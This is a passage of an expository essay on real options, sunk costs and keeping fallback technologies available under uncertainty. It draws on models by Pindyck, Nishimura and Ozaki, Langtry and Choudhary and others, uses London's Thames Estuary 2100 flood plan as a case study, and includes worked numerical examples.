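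Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, models sunk costs and a lasting pollutant together. In the numerical example, a country emits 300,000 tons a year and can stop permanently by committing $2 billion, all of it sunk. Two percent of the accumulated pollutant decays each year. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year, but that figure changes unpredictably, with a volatility of 20 percent. At a 4 percent discount rate and ignoring uncertainty, the policy is worth adopting once the damage reaches $16 a ton, so the country would act today. Accounting for uncertainty raises the threshold to $32, so it should wait.

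The threshold doubles for the same reason that an irreversible investment in the previous section had to be worth twice its cost. A longer-lasting pollutant lowers the threshold but does not remove the doubling. If the stock never decayed, the threshold would be about $21, compared with $11 without uncertainty. With the original decay rate and a volatility of 40 percent, it would be almost $60. Pindyck explains that adopting the policy commits the country to the cost of changing the whole future path of emissions, while a short delay adds only the emissions from that period.

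The argument against the fallback depends on the cost being sunk, and Pindyck concedes that treating all of it as sunk may be extreme. A government can repeal a tax more easily than it can recover the cost of a scrubber. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, which simulates the choice between waiting and acting, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one.

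The result also depends on what is uncertain. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, assume that people know how harmful the pollutant is but that its stock fluctuates, and fluctuates more when it is larger. Abatement money is sunk in their model too, yet if the fluctuations are large enough, the planner should cut emissions immediately. Pindyck also tried a fluctuating stock and again found that more uncertainty favours waiting. The crucial difference seems to be that his fluctuations are equally large whatever the stock, whereas in Saphores and Carr's model lower emissions also make the stock steadier, which is valuable because damage rises faster than the stock.

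| Model | Is abatement money sunk? | What is uncertain? | Effect on action today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolstad | Partly | Net benefit of less pollution | More learning can raise or lower it |
| Ulph and Ulph | No | Damage from warming | More learning usually lowers it |
| Pindyck | Fully | Damage per ton, or the stock | More uncertainty delays it |
| Saphores and Carr | Fully | The stock | Large uncertainty calls for immediate cuts |

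The models also treat uncertainty differently. Kolstad and Ulph and Ulph vary how much the planner will learn about a fixed unknown, while Pindyck varies how much the damage itself fluctuates, so some uncertainty always remains. Pindyck's threshold is therefore the wrong one for someone who expects research to settle a question within ten years.

None of these comparisons includes the money that goes into the polluting path if a country delays. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva, 2019) does. If owners can't convert coal plants to another use, and climate policy will eventually make them unprofitable, society should stop building them earlier than if it could convert them. This holds even without uncertainty, although in the simulations it appears only under stringent climate targets. Delaying an irreversible clean investment is therefore less attractive when it leads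 to irreversible investment in polluting plants.

Lange and Treich (2008), in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy*, conclude that neither uncertainty nor learning is a general argument for higher or lower emissions today. The evidence supports this conclusion. A planner can't tell which direction the option argument supports without knowing which costs are sunk and what is uncertain.

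### When only action brings news

Information often arrives only when someone acts, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that it arrives with time regardless. A company has to drill to learn whether a field holds oil, and a regulator may discover some harms of an AI system only after people have started using it. In such cases, waiting causes delay without providing any information, so quasi-option value is zero.

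The project described earlier costs 100 and will be worth 160 or 60, with equal chance. Waiting for free news was worth 30. If the news comes only from building, waiting is worth 10, the same as building at once. But if the investor can first build a tenth of the project as a pilot, that tenth costs 10, returns 16 or 6, and reveals which case is true. In the good case the investor builds the rest and earns 60 in all, and in the bad case the investor stops after losing 4, so the average gain is 28.

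*Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) uses the term "testing value" for the extra gain from being able to learn by acting. The pilot's testing value is 18, the difference between 28 and 10.

The best size for a trial depends on how much a small one reveals. Attanasi and Montesano discuss a 1984 model by Freeman in which any amount of development, however small, reveals everything. The best trial is then as small as possible and costs almost nothing, so the investor does nearly as well as if the information were free. Attanasi and Montesano think larger trials usually reveal more. For example, deeper drilling is more likely to settle whether there is oil, and felling a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out.

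Suppose the tenth-size pilot has only a 30 percent chance of settling the question, and the investor goes ahead with the rest of the project if it remains unsettled. The plan is then worth 15.4. A pilot half the size of the project, with an 80 percent chance of settling the question, is worth 18. The larger pilot is better even though it loses 20 instead of 4 in the bad case.

A chance to test can also lead to more caution. A planner who expects no new information may clear a whole forest because clearing looks better on average, while one who can test may clear part of it and stop.

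### The cost of half a commitment

Building more of a technology can also make it cheaper, so a company or government that divides its money between technologies may give up part of the fall in cost. Solar panels are the usual example, since their cost has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production over the long run. At that rate, if the first unit costs 100, the 64th unit, after six doublings, costs 26. If a government instead divides the 64 units equally between two technologies with the same starting cost and rate of decline, each goes through only five doublings and ends at 33. The final unit cost is a quarter higher, and the total cost of the 64 units is more than a fifth higher.

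Commitment to a technology can also strengthen the case for further commitment. In the model of Baldwin and colleagues, the optimal subsidy for a technology that becomes cheaper with use is its learning rate multiplied by the sum of its optimal growth rate and its depreciation rate. If depreciation is 5 percent a year, a sector that should grow by 20 percent a year should receive two and a half times the subsidy of one that should grow by 5 percent. The larger subsidy then justifies still faster growth. The same increasing returns produced lock-in in Arthur's model, but here they are a benefit, provided that the government has backed the right technology.

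Similarly, it may make sense to build offshore wind turbines even where onshore wind or solar power is cheaper, in the hope that building them will lower their cost. A VoxEU summary of work by Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte gives another reason to start early with expensive options, which applies even if nobody expects the technology to improve. Cutting emissions takes time and requires long-lived equipment, so it can be right to start in the sectors where cuts are hardest and most expensive.

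*When Starting with the Most Expensive Option Makes Sense* (2018) argues for substantial investment at the start even if the best carbon price begins low and rises slowly. It may be better to spend $25 to avoid the last ton of carbon in public transport, where clean equipment is expensive, than to spend less per ton in a sector that is cheaper to clean up. A city that needs 30 years to build a rail network and has 30 years to eliminate its emissions can't do its five-year projects first. Similarly, the owner of a fallback that takes ten years to build has to commit to it long before knowing whether it will be needed.

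But a government can fund several technologies without dividing the money equally. In the solar example, suppose it puts 60 units into the main technology and 4 into a rival. The main technology's final cost rises by only 2 percent, from 26.2 to 26.8. The rival's cost drops from 100 to 64, because the first doublings need little production. The government also learns whether the rival's cost is falling as fast as it had hoped, and can move more money to the rival if it is.

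This reply is convincing for technologies that can be built in small units. It is weaker for a reactor design, where the smallest useful trial may be an entire plant, or for a railway, where a tenth of the line may attract almost no passengers. A small stake also helps little if the rival technology would need most of the market before its cost fell far enough to compete.

### A test for a real case

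Before paying for a fallback, a company should ask which step is harder to undo and what will produce the information it is waiting for.

In the three-plant example, both answers favour the convertible plant, as long as the premium is below the break-even level.

Now suppose the second fuel is hydrogen, and the company doesn't know whether a plant can run on it cheaply. It won't find out by burning gas in a convertible plant for 15 years. Someone has to run a plant on hydrogen, and if every company waits for another to go first, none of them will find out. The company may do better to pay for a small trial, or join one, than to pay for convertibility alone.

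If keeping hydrogen available also requires a pipeline with no other use, much of the fallback's cost can't be recovered. The company should then ask whether it could wait to build the pipeline until it knows more and still finish in time.

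## How should the premium be judged when probabilities are unknown?

Every break-even premium so far has depended on p, the chance of expensive gas, and Pindyck's investment threshold depends on volatility. The owner of a copper mine can estimate volatility from decades of metal prices, but a power company trying to predict the cost of hydrogen in 2045 has no comparable record. Its guess matters because raising volatility from 10 to 30 percent doubled the threshold in the earlier example.

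Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model. A company in that position can use a decision rule that does not require probabilities, or work out which probabilities would change its choice.

### Three rules, three plants

Suppose the manufacturer charges a premium of 8 for the convertible plant, Path F. The plant then costs 108 if gas stays cheap and 138 if gas becomes expensive. Regret, in the last column, is a plant's cost in a given future minus the cost of the cheapest plant for that future.

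| | Gas stays cheap | Gas becomes expensive | Average cost at p = 0.2 | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path L (gas only) | 100 | 160 | 112 | 160 | 40 |
| Path A (second fuel) | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 20 |
| Path F (convertible) | 108 | 138 | 114 | 138 | 18 |

If the company trusts its estimate that p is 0.2, it should build Path L, which is 2 cheaper on average than Path F. If it refuses to estimate p and wants the best worst case, it should build Path A, which never costs more than 120. If it wants to minimize its maximum regret, it should build Path F, where that maximum is 18.

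The rules also imply different premiums. Path F's largest regret is the premium plus the switching cost of 10, so a company that minimises regret should prefer it to Path A at any premium below 10. A company that looks only at the worst case should pay no premium, because even without one Path F costs 130 when gas is expensive, while Path A costs 120. Someone who argues that "we must prepare for the worst" is therefore arguing for skipping gas rather than buying a fallback.

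A drawback of regret is that it depends on which alternatives are on the list. Suppose a regulator bans gas-only plants. A company that minimises its largest regret would not have built Path L, but the ban still changes its choice from Path F to Path A. With Path L gone, the cheapest plant in the cheap-gas future is Path F, at 108, so Path A's largest regret drops from 20 to 12 while Path F's stays at 18. A planner who wants a particular answer can sometimes get it by adding or removing an alternative that nobody intends to build.

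The worst-case rule doesn't have this problem, but a single far-fetched future can determine the choice. Suppose an adviser points out that the second fuel might become scarce while gas is also expensive, which would push Path A's cost to 250. Path L would still cost 160, and Path F would stay on gas and cost 168. A company that follows the rule must now build Path L, however unlikely the adviser's story is. Far-fetched futures can also change the result of the regret rule. If the list includes a future in which gas is expensive and the conversion doesn't work, Path F costs 168 and Path A costs 120 in that future. Path F's largest regret is then 48, and Path A becomes the choice.

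Even these rules need a rough judgement about probability, because using them means deciding which futures are too unlikely to include.

### Which probabilities would justify the fallback?

The company can also work out which values of p would make Path F the cheapest on average. At a premium of 8, these are the values between 0.27 and 0.40. Below that range Path L is cheapest, and above it Path A is. The company therefore only needs to judge whether p plausibly lies within the range. If the optimists on its board put p at 0.05 and the pessimists put it at 0.20, they should all vote for Path L, because both estimates are below 0.27.

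The answer is less clear if the plausible range is wider than the range that favours the fallback. Suppose the board can say only that p is between 0.2 and 0.5. Within that range, Path F costs on average at most 3 more than the best plant, while Path L could cost 10 more and Path A could cost 8 more. This is a reasonable case for Path F, and unlike the regret table, it excludes the possibilities that cheap gas is certain or that expensive gas is certain.

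The convertible plant saves only 2 on average even at p = 1/3, where it does best. At this premium, it mostly protects the company against being wrong about p.

A lower premium would widen the range, as in the earlier example with a premium of 5, while a premium of 9 would shrink it to between 0.30 and 0.37. A company that can't learn much more about gas prices may therefore do better to negotiate a lower premium with the manufacturer than to commission another forecast.

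### What ambiguity does to an option

Economists call it Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity, when someone has a set of possible probabilities and doesn't know which is right. Nishimura and Ozaki (2007), in *Irreversible investment and Knightian uncertainty*, found that it affects the value of an investment opportunity in the opposite direction to ordinary risk. The firm in their model is indifferent to risk but dislikes ambiguity, so it judges every plan by the least favourable probability in the set.

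A working-paper version, Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, illustrates this with a patent whose owner must build a factory that has no other use. The project from earlier sections, which costs 100 and will be worth 160 or 60, behaves in the same way:

| | Build now | Wait for the news | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 160 or 60, even odds | 10 | 30 | 20 |
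| More risk: worth 180 or 40, even odds | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Ambiguity: worth 160 or 60, chance of 160 between 40% and 60% | 0 | 24 | 24 |

More risk makes the opportunity more valuable and is a reason to wait, because an investor who waits can take the larger gain and avoid the larger loss. More ambiguity is also a reason to wait, even though it makes the opportunity less valuable. The investor now assumes that the chance of the good outcome is only 40 percent, which reduces the value of a finished project by more than it reduces the value of the option to build.

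In the full model, profits follow the same random walk as in McDonald and Siegel's model, but the firm is unsure of their growth rate. The rate could lie anywhere between μ − κσ and μ + κσ, where μ is the firm's original estimate, σ is the volatility and κ measures the ambiguity. The firm plans for the lowest rate. With a discount rate of 4 percent, no expected growth and a volatility of 20 percent, the formulas imply that a firm facing no ambiguity should build once yearly profits reach 8 percent of the construction cost. If κ is 0.1, growth could be two percentage points lower than the estimate, and the firm should wait until profits reach about 9.5 percent.

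The threshold moves the other way when it is expressed as a project value, falling from 2 times the construction cost to about 1.6 times. The firm still needs higher profits before it builds, because it now values the same profits a third lower, which more than offsets the fall in the threshold.

Two features of the model limit its use for a fallback. The firm considers only random walks that have the same volatility and differ in growth, so the model does not help a company that doesn't know the volatility. The effect of ambiguity on waiting also depends on whether the irreversible step begins or ends the uncertainty. Nishimura and Ozaki had found in a model of job search that more ambiguity makes people stop searching sooner, because accepting a job ends the uncertainty, whereas building a factory begins it.

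For the power company, Path A is more like accepting the job, because it ends any worry about gas. A company that plans for the highest plausible p should build Path L if that figure is below 0.27, Path F if it is between 0.27 and 0.40, and Path A if it is higher. The fallback therefore becomes attractive as ambiguity grows, but is pointless once ambiguity is large enough.

The result depends mostly on which probabilities are included in the set. *Robust Investment Decisions and The Value of Waiting to Invest* explains that models of this kind replace the firm's estimate with the worst value in the set and then proceed as if there were no ambiguity. A board member who persuades colleagues to raise the upper limit for p from 0.35 to 0.45 has changed the decision, even if everyone still thinks 0.2 is the most likely value.

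### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Robust decision making, a method associated with the research organisation RAND, puts probabilities near the end of the analysis. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, present it as an alternative to analysis that starts from a best forecast. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that the quest for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. The method proceeds roughly as follows:

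1. The people involved agree on what would count as success, which plans to consider and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to run every plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without saying which are likely.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate a plan's failures from its successes.
4. The decision makers compare the plans' costs and weaknesses, and ask whether the conditions for failure are likely enough to worry about.
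5. Analysts modify the plans to remove the weaknesses and run them again.

Suppose the power company decides that a plant fails if its lifetime cost exceeds 140. The costs of gas, the second fuel and conversion can all vary. Path L fails if the cost of gas alone pushes it above 140, and Path A fails if the cost of the second fuel alone pushes it above 140. Path F, the convertible plant, carries a premium of 8, so it fails only if staying on gas and converting would both cost more than 132 before the premium.

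The same search shows that the company has a margin of only 2 in the original figures, where conversion brings the cost to 130 before the premium. The company should therefore get a firm price for the conversion work before it signs anything. The thin margin would be easy to miss in a table of average costs, because a small rise in the switching cost barely changes the average.

With three unknowns, the company can do this on paper. The computer is useful when there are a dozen unknowns and nobody can guess which combinations matter. But the results still depend on the inputs. If the company had set the limit at 135 instead of 140, Path F would fail in the ordinary expensive-gas future, where it costs 138. And if the model is wrong about how conversion works, that error will affect all thousand runs.

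### Deciding in advance when to change course

A stress test can identify a good plan without settling when to take the later steps. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for timing them, using water management in the Rhine delta as the example. Planners first set objectives and compare them with what would happen under current policy in a range of futures. They then list possible actions and work out how long each would keep meeting the objectives. An action reaches its tipping point when it stops meeting them, and the date when that happens, called its sell-by date, differs from one future to another.

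The date only has to be roughly right. For example, it is enough to know that a dike will probably remain adequate for 50 years, and for at least 40 and at most 60.

Planners then join the actions into sequences and draw them like a metro map. Each action is a line, a tipping point is a terminus, and transfer stations show which actions are still available from there. In an illustrative map with four possible actions, current policy misses its targets after four years. Two of the actions would then work for a century in every scenario, one would last about five years, and one would work for a century in all but one scenario. A decision maker can see from the map that the five-year action would soon need replacing, and that the last action is risky but leaves room to switch if it fails.

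Once planners have chosen a few preferred routes, they decide what to do immediately, what else to do now to keep later steps possible, and what to monitor. A signpost is the information they track, and a trigger is the value at which they act. For the power company, signposts could include the price of gas and the number of firms still selling the second fuel. The trigger has to come early enough to complete the next step before the tipping point. If conversion takes three years, the trigger has to come at least three years before gas becomes unaffordable.

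In the Rhine case, Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that current policy would be adequate for about 30 years and that improvements could add another ten. The map also shows where one choice rules out another. The authorities can protect the land around the IJsselmeer, a large freshwater lake, by letting the lake rise with the sea behind higher dikes, or by installing big pumps to keep the water at today's level. If they choose the pumps, they can no longer raise the lake to store water for droughts, which someone planning only for floods could easily miss.

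The case was an illustration with many simplifying assumptions, partly because planning methods are hard to test. According to the paper, which cites earlier work on this point, following one plan over time proves little about the method unless a competing plan runs in parallel.

### The Thames Estuary

The Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defence in England, has used an adaptive plan for London since 2012. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), a five-year review of the plan, states that the plan assumes 90 centimetres of sea level rise by 2100 but can adapt to as much as 2.7 metres. The plan has ten indicators. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency checks them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. The indicators include the number of people living in the estuary and the condition of the flood defences,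 and the agency also tracks the rate of sea level rise.

The first full update brought two deadlines forward, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The deadline for upgrading the defences upstream of the barrier moved from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing how to replace or upgrade the present barrier moved from 2050 to 2040. The chosen option has to be working by 2070.

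The update also contains some evidence for keeping options open. The agency had originally favoured upgrading the existing barrier at Woolwich or building a new one at Long Reach. When it reviewed the economics, it found that the costs and benefits of all the options had become much more similar, so it kept them all, including flood storage and a barrier at Gravesend Reach. If it had kept only its two favourites in 2012, it would have lost alternatives that now look competitive.

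In August 2026, however, Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the agency is closing the gates more often than it expected. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* gives the reported cost as at least £20 billion.

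The plan allows 30 years between the decision in 2040 and a working replacement in 2070. If the agency needs that long, having a barrier ready by 2050 required a decision in 2020, and having one ready by 2060 requires a decision by 2030. The agency may be able to build faster, and the 30 years probably include some slack. Still, even with regular reviews, the agency may have come close to missing the deadline for a decision, or may already have missed it.

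Monitoring did give some warning. In its 2021 review, the agency found that sea level rise had accelerated and defences were deteriorating faster, and concluded that it needed to understand future barrier closures better. An organisation with a fixed plan might have noticed later. But nobody can observe how London would have fared under a fixed plan, so the case shows how an adaptive plan works more clearly than how much it is worth.

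### Should planners still calculate option values?

Kwakkel, who helped develop the pathways method, thinks real options analysis is the wrong tool for such decisions and gives three reasons in *Is real options analysis fit for purpose in supporting climate adaptation planning* (2020).

One objection is that an option's value depends on which plan without options the analyst compares it with, and that plan is often unclear. At p = 0.5, for example, convertibility is worth 15 compared with Path L but only 5 compared with Path A. The break-even premium is measured against the cheaper of those two plants, but a company can't tell which is cheaper unless it knows whether p is above or below 1/3, so the objection still has some force under deep uncertainty.

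Kwakkel also raises the most serious objection, that probabilities are meaningless over the long periods involved in climate adaptation. The Environment Agency moved one deadline by 15 years after about a decade of monitoring, which suggests that any precise probability for the sea level in 2100 should be treated with caution. But "meaningless" seems too strong. Planners who ignore a 5-metre rise by 2050 but prepare for 90 centimetres by 2100 are relying on a reasonable judgement about likelihood.

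The company can use an average cost to compare plants even if it would not pay that amount in any possible future. At p = 0.2, the convertible plant costs 114 on average, but the company will pay either 108 or 138. This gap between the average and the actual cost matters more to a city with one barrier than to a utility with 50 plants.

These are good reasons not to rely on a single option value, but weaker reasons to stop calculating, because a pathways map doesn't show how much to spend on keeping a route open. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest a scorecard of costs and benefits for each route, and mention Dutch studies that had already used real options analysis to cost pathways for freshwater supply. Analysts in New Zealand have combined the two methods in actual decisions. *A novel illustration of real options analysis* describes a flood management plan and a coastal hazards strategy that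 both used adaptive pathways over 100 years, with real options analysis to value the flexible choices.

The methods fit together best if the analyst solves for the probability instead of assuming it. Planners can use the map to list the next steps, their sell-by dates and the cost of keeping each one available. They can then calculate how likely a bad future must be to justify that cost. Suppose that, in today's money, keeping a site free for a future barrier costs £10 million and would save £500 million if the sea rose quickly. The site is worth keeping if the chance of a rapid rise is above 2 percent. Experts who can't agree whether that chance is 5 percent or 30 percent can still agree to keep the site.

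## What do energy models say that keeping options open is worth?

The costs of the power company's three plants are invented, but energy researchers have also estimated the value of flexibility using the costs of real technologies. One detailed example is *The value of hedging against energy storage uncertainties when designing energy parks* (Langtry and Choudhary, 2025), which considers a company that makes hydrogen from wind and solar power and needs to store electricity for calm nights. Langtry and Choudhary based the site on a proposal for a 250-megawatt hydrogen plant in the Port of Rotterdam.

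The company can choose among lithium-ion batteries, sodium-sulphur batteries, vanadium flow batteries and compressed air. It doesn't know exactly how much each will cost, how long each will last or how much electricity each will lose. On average estimates, compressed air costs €50 per kilowatt-hour of capacity and returns 60 percent of the electricity put into it, while lithium-ion costs €200 and returns 92 percent.

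The company designs the system in two stages. It first picks a storage technology and rough sizes for the wind, solar and storage. It then builds a small demonstrator of that technology, measures how well it works and sets the final sizes. To keep its choice of technology open until then, the company also has to build demonstrators of the other three technologies and sign contracts that give it the right to buy those technologies.

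Langtry and Choudhary define the value of this wider choice as

Value of optionality = E_z{max over a in Â of E[u(a, θ) | z]} − E_z{max over a in A of E[u(a, θ) | z]}

Here θ is the true performance of the storage and z is what the demonstrators show. A is the list of designs that use the original technology, Â is the longer list that also includes the other designs, and u is the benefit of a design, here its cost with a minus sign. For each possible result z, the company picks the best design on its list. The formula averages over all the results and subtracts the average for the short list from the average for the long one. It leaves out the separate value of learning about the original technology, because the company learns the same things in both terms.

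On today's estimates, sodium-sulphur batteries are the best choice, and the park costs €124.1 million a year. If the company can adjust the sizes after testing the batteries, the average cost drops by 18 percent to €102.0 million. If it can also switch technology, the cost drops by a further 13 percent to €88.7 million. Langtry and Choudhary simulated 250 possible sets of test results, and the company switched in 132 of them, 123 times to lithium-ion. Initial estimates put lithium-ion at €26 million a year more than sodium-sulphur, so a technology can be a good fallback even if it first looks much more expensive.

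The right to switch therefore saves €13.3 million a year, or €266 million over 20 years before discounting. Langtry and Choudhary estimate that this right costs €20 million for each extra technology, or €60 million in all. They consider this conservative, because mid-scale demonstrators funded by the British government have received about €10 million each. Even at a 5 percent discount rate, the savings are worth about €166 million when the park opens.

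Some of the €60 million looks wasted, though. Vanadium batteries and compressed air were the best choice in only nine of the 250 simulations, and keeping both available costs €40 million, or €2 million a year. To recover that cost, they would have to save about €55 million a year in those nine simulations, which is implausible when the whole park costs €88.7 million on average. The company would probably do better to keep only lithium-ion as a fallback.

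The value of the right to switch doesn't depend much on how accurate the demonstrators are. In the main case, the error in each measurement is a quarter of the original uncertainty. If the error is half the original uncertainty, the right is still worth €9.8 million a year, and if it is a tenth, €15.1 million. The gain from adjusting the sizes is less stable. It rises from €22.1 million a year to €39.2 million if electricity prices are 10 percent higher, and to €32.1 million if they are 10 percent lower, so the 18 percent saving is only a rough guide.

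Risk aversion makes almost no difference to the value of the right to switch in the energy park. The right was worth €13.5 million a year even when Langtry and Choudhary gave the most expensive tenth of outcomes six times the weight of the others. Risk aversion mattered more in the three-plant example, where the price of gas was the only risk. Most of the risk in the energy park comes from the weather and the hydrogen plant's demand for electricity, which remain uncertain whichever battery the company buys.

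### A second technology instead of an option

Langtry and Choudhary then let the company install two kinds of storage together. In one design, lithium-ion batteries store small amounts of electricity for short periods, while compressed air stores larger amounts for longer.

A park with two technologies chosen at the start costs €87.5 million a year after the company has adjusted the sizes. The right to switch to the remaining two technologies would save another €1.8 million a year, or €36 million over 20 years, but would cost €40 million. The table adds up the costs in millions of euros, assuming every technology, including the first, costs €20 million to develop.

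| Storage plan | Cost per year | Cost over 20 years | Development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One technology, chosen at the start | 102.0 | 2,040 | 20 | 2,060 |
| One technology, chosen after testing all four | 88.7 | 1,774 | 80 | 1,854 |
| Two technologies, chosen at the start | 87.5 | 1,750 | 40 | 1,790 |
| Two technologies, chosen after testing all four | 85.7 | 1,714 | 80 | 1,794 |

The last two plans differ by only €4 million, but discounting makes the answer clearer. At a 5 percent discount rate, the right to switch is worth about €22 million to a company with two technologies, while most of the €40 million is due before the park opens.

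The first result, that the right to switch is worth €13.3 million a year, comes from a comparison with a park that has only sodium-sulphur batteries. A single technology with the right to switch is worth nothing compared with a park that has two kinds of storage, because it costs more. This illustrates Kwakkel's objection about comparison plans.

Diversification works well here partly because the two technologies do different jobs. Adding the second lowers the expected cost from €124.1 million to €114.0 million a year, even before the company has tested anything. This €10.1 million is part of the €14.5 million that the second technology eventually saves. The remaining €4.4 million comes from learning, since a company that hasn't already built both technologies at full size can buy more of whichever performs better in the tests.

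Langtry and Choudhary warn that their results may not apply to parks with different weather, industrial loads or mixes of generation. For example, a second technology that did the same job as the first would save less.

### One plan for now, many for later

Planners of whole power systems often assume one future, find the cheapest plan for it, and then do the same for a few others. In *A Multistage Stochastic Transmission Expansion Algorithm for Wide-Area Planning under Uncertainty*, a report to the US Department of Energy, Webster explains that this method can't identify investments that provide flexibility or that planners should postpone.

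The three plants show why. A planner who assumes cheap gas will choose Path L, and one who assumes expensive gas will choose Path A. Neither will choose the convertible plant, even if it is the cheapest on average. Adding more scenarios doesn't help, because the planner in each one still knows the future and so has no reason to pay for flexibility.

In 2022, Webster, Zhao and colleagues instead looked for a single near-term plan that would work across a wide range of future costs and could be followed by different later plans, depending on the costs that actually occur. Every later plan had to meet an aggressive target for cutting emissions. According to Penn State's *New model to help reframe the transition to low-carbon electric power*, the team used 2,000 scenarios and minimised the average total cost, including a penalty for failing to meet demand. The candidate technologies were nuclear,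 gas, solar, wind, geothermal and coal, with and without carbon capture.

In the modelling, there was option value in not ruling out some technologies early. A few types of portfolio, which included wind, solar and gas with carbon capture, did well in many of the modelled futures, while other combinations were uncompetitive in all of them. This supports keeping a shortlist of technologies available, but it does not justify paying to keep every one. Vanadium batteries in the Rotterdam example would be a likely candidate to drop.

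*Managing Uncertainty with Intelligent Scenarios* (Webster, 2024) uses a simpler example, based on the Texas grid, to show how considering later choices changes a near-term plan. A planner builds plants in 2030 and again in 2040. Gas prices, demand growth, the emissions limit and the cost of nuclear plants are uncertain until 2040. The plan with the lowest average cost holds back on efficient gas plants in 2030 because the planner can build more later if the system needs them.

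Risk aversion matters more in Texas than in Rotterdam. Planners who focus on the most expensive scenarios invest more in 2030 to prepare for them. The most cautious plan that Webster tested did best in those scenarios but was the most expensive in most others.

Webster's work on transmission in the western United States also found significant option value in postponing some new lines, even though lines there typically take ten years to plan. Some lines that look useful today would create new congestion in certain futures.

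Keeping options open can mean building more now. Morris (2013), in a thesis that Webster supervised, argues for investing more in low-carbon technologies than near-term targets require. An industry can expand only so fast, so a country that builds little now may be unable to build enough later. Early investment also spreads the emissions cuts over time and is likely to make the technologies cheaper. The planner in the Texas example can wait to build gas plants because they will still be available in 2040, but a country that waits to develop a low-carbon industry may not have one when it needs it.

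### Why a company with more options may build less

A company that can choose when to build may put off building for a long time. *Risk, flexibility, and investment in Fischer–Tropsch fuels* (Mehrara, Zetterholm and colleagues, 2026) models plants in Sweden that would turn forest residues, electricity or both into liquid fuel. The Fischer–Tropsch process makes the fuel from carbon monoxide and hydrogen. The prices of biomass, electricity, carbon dioxide and fuel are uncertain, and the investor's only flexibility is to delay. The investor can build or wait each year until the tenth, when it must build or give up.

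Simulated investors who built a plant waited until the last year to do so, in every market scenario and for every type of plant. In the scenario with the most stable prices, 59 percent of investors built a plant that combined biomass, electricity and carbon storage. Only 21 percent built one that ran on electricity alone, but this share rose to 41 percent if the plant could sell into a separate market for aviation fuel made with electricity. Mehrara and colleagues conclude that a large gap between input and fuel prices may not be enough to trigger investment in a volatile market.

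But the delays also reflect the assumption that fuel prices will tend to rise. Road fuel starts at €98 per megawatt-hour and grows by an average of 1.6 percent a year in the stable scenario and 3.3 percent in the other two. Rising prices can justify waiting even if the investor knows them in advance and so learns nothing by waiting. Suppose a plant costs 100 and will earn 5 next year, with earnings growing by 5 percent a year forever. At the 8 percent discount rate that Mehrara and colleagues use, the net present value is 66.7 if the investor builds now and 69.4 if the investor builds a year later.

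The results therefore don't show how much of the delay is due to uncertainty. Since nobody invested before the final year, the length of the delay also depends on the ten-year limit. Investors with 15 years to decide would probably have waited longer.

Having a second technology to choose from can cause further delay. *How to proceed with competing alternative energy technologies* (Siddiqui and Fleten, 2010) models a firm that can either build an existing renewable technology or start a programme to lower the cost of a new one, which could supply more electricity. Having both options makes the firm's portfolio more valuable but makes the firm less likely to choose either.

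This is easiest to see when building the existing technology rules out the new one. If electricity prices are low, the firm waits. At somewhat higher prices it builds the existing technology, and at much higher prices it starts the programme for the new one. If price volatility is low enough, the firm also waits at prices between those last two ranges, because it can't yet tell which technology will be better. A firm that could build only the existing technology would build it at those prices.

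### When a better technology is on its way

A cement company can already capture its carbon dioxide and pay to store it underground, but in future it may be able to turn some of the gas into products and sell them. *CO2 storage or utilization?* (Thijssen, Kort and Lavrutich, 2023) examines whether the company should wait for this more profitable technology. In the model, the price of carbon dioxide follows a random walk and nobody knows when the new technology will arrive. The company can choose when to install storage and whether to add the new technology later.

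They find that the company should install storage at a slightly lower carbon price if it expects the better technology, so this expectation doesn't delay storage. The price falls further if the company will be able to use more of its carbon dioxide. A more volatile carbon price, however, delays both technologies.

Storage and utilization both need a capture plant, so a company that has installed storage can keep the plant and add utilization when it becomes available. The value of installing storage today therefore includes part of the later profit. Thijssen and colleagues calculate that part by multiplying the value of adding utilization by λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the yearly rate at which utilization technology might arrive and ρ is the discount rate. If the arrival rate is 10 percent a year and the discount rate is 5 percent, the company should count two-thirds of that value.

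The first investment is thus a step towards the second, whereas Siddiqui and Fleten's firm may lose the chance to use the new technology if it builds the old one. If the new technology required a completely different capture plant, the cement company would have more reason to wait.

A fallback that can be added later may also encourage investment in the path prone to lock-in. According to *Investment risks under uncertain climate change policy* (2007), the option to add carbon capture to a coal plant protects its owner against high carbon prices and could therefore accelerate investment in coal. Bernanke's bad-news principle supports this conclusion. The owner gains from the option, but a government that wants to reduce emissions may end up with more coal plants, and carbon prices may never rise enough to make their owners add carbon capture.

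### How far to trust the figures

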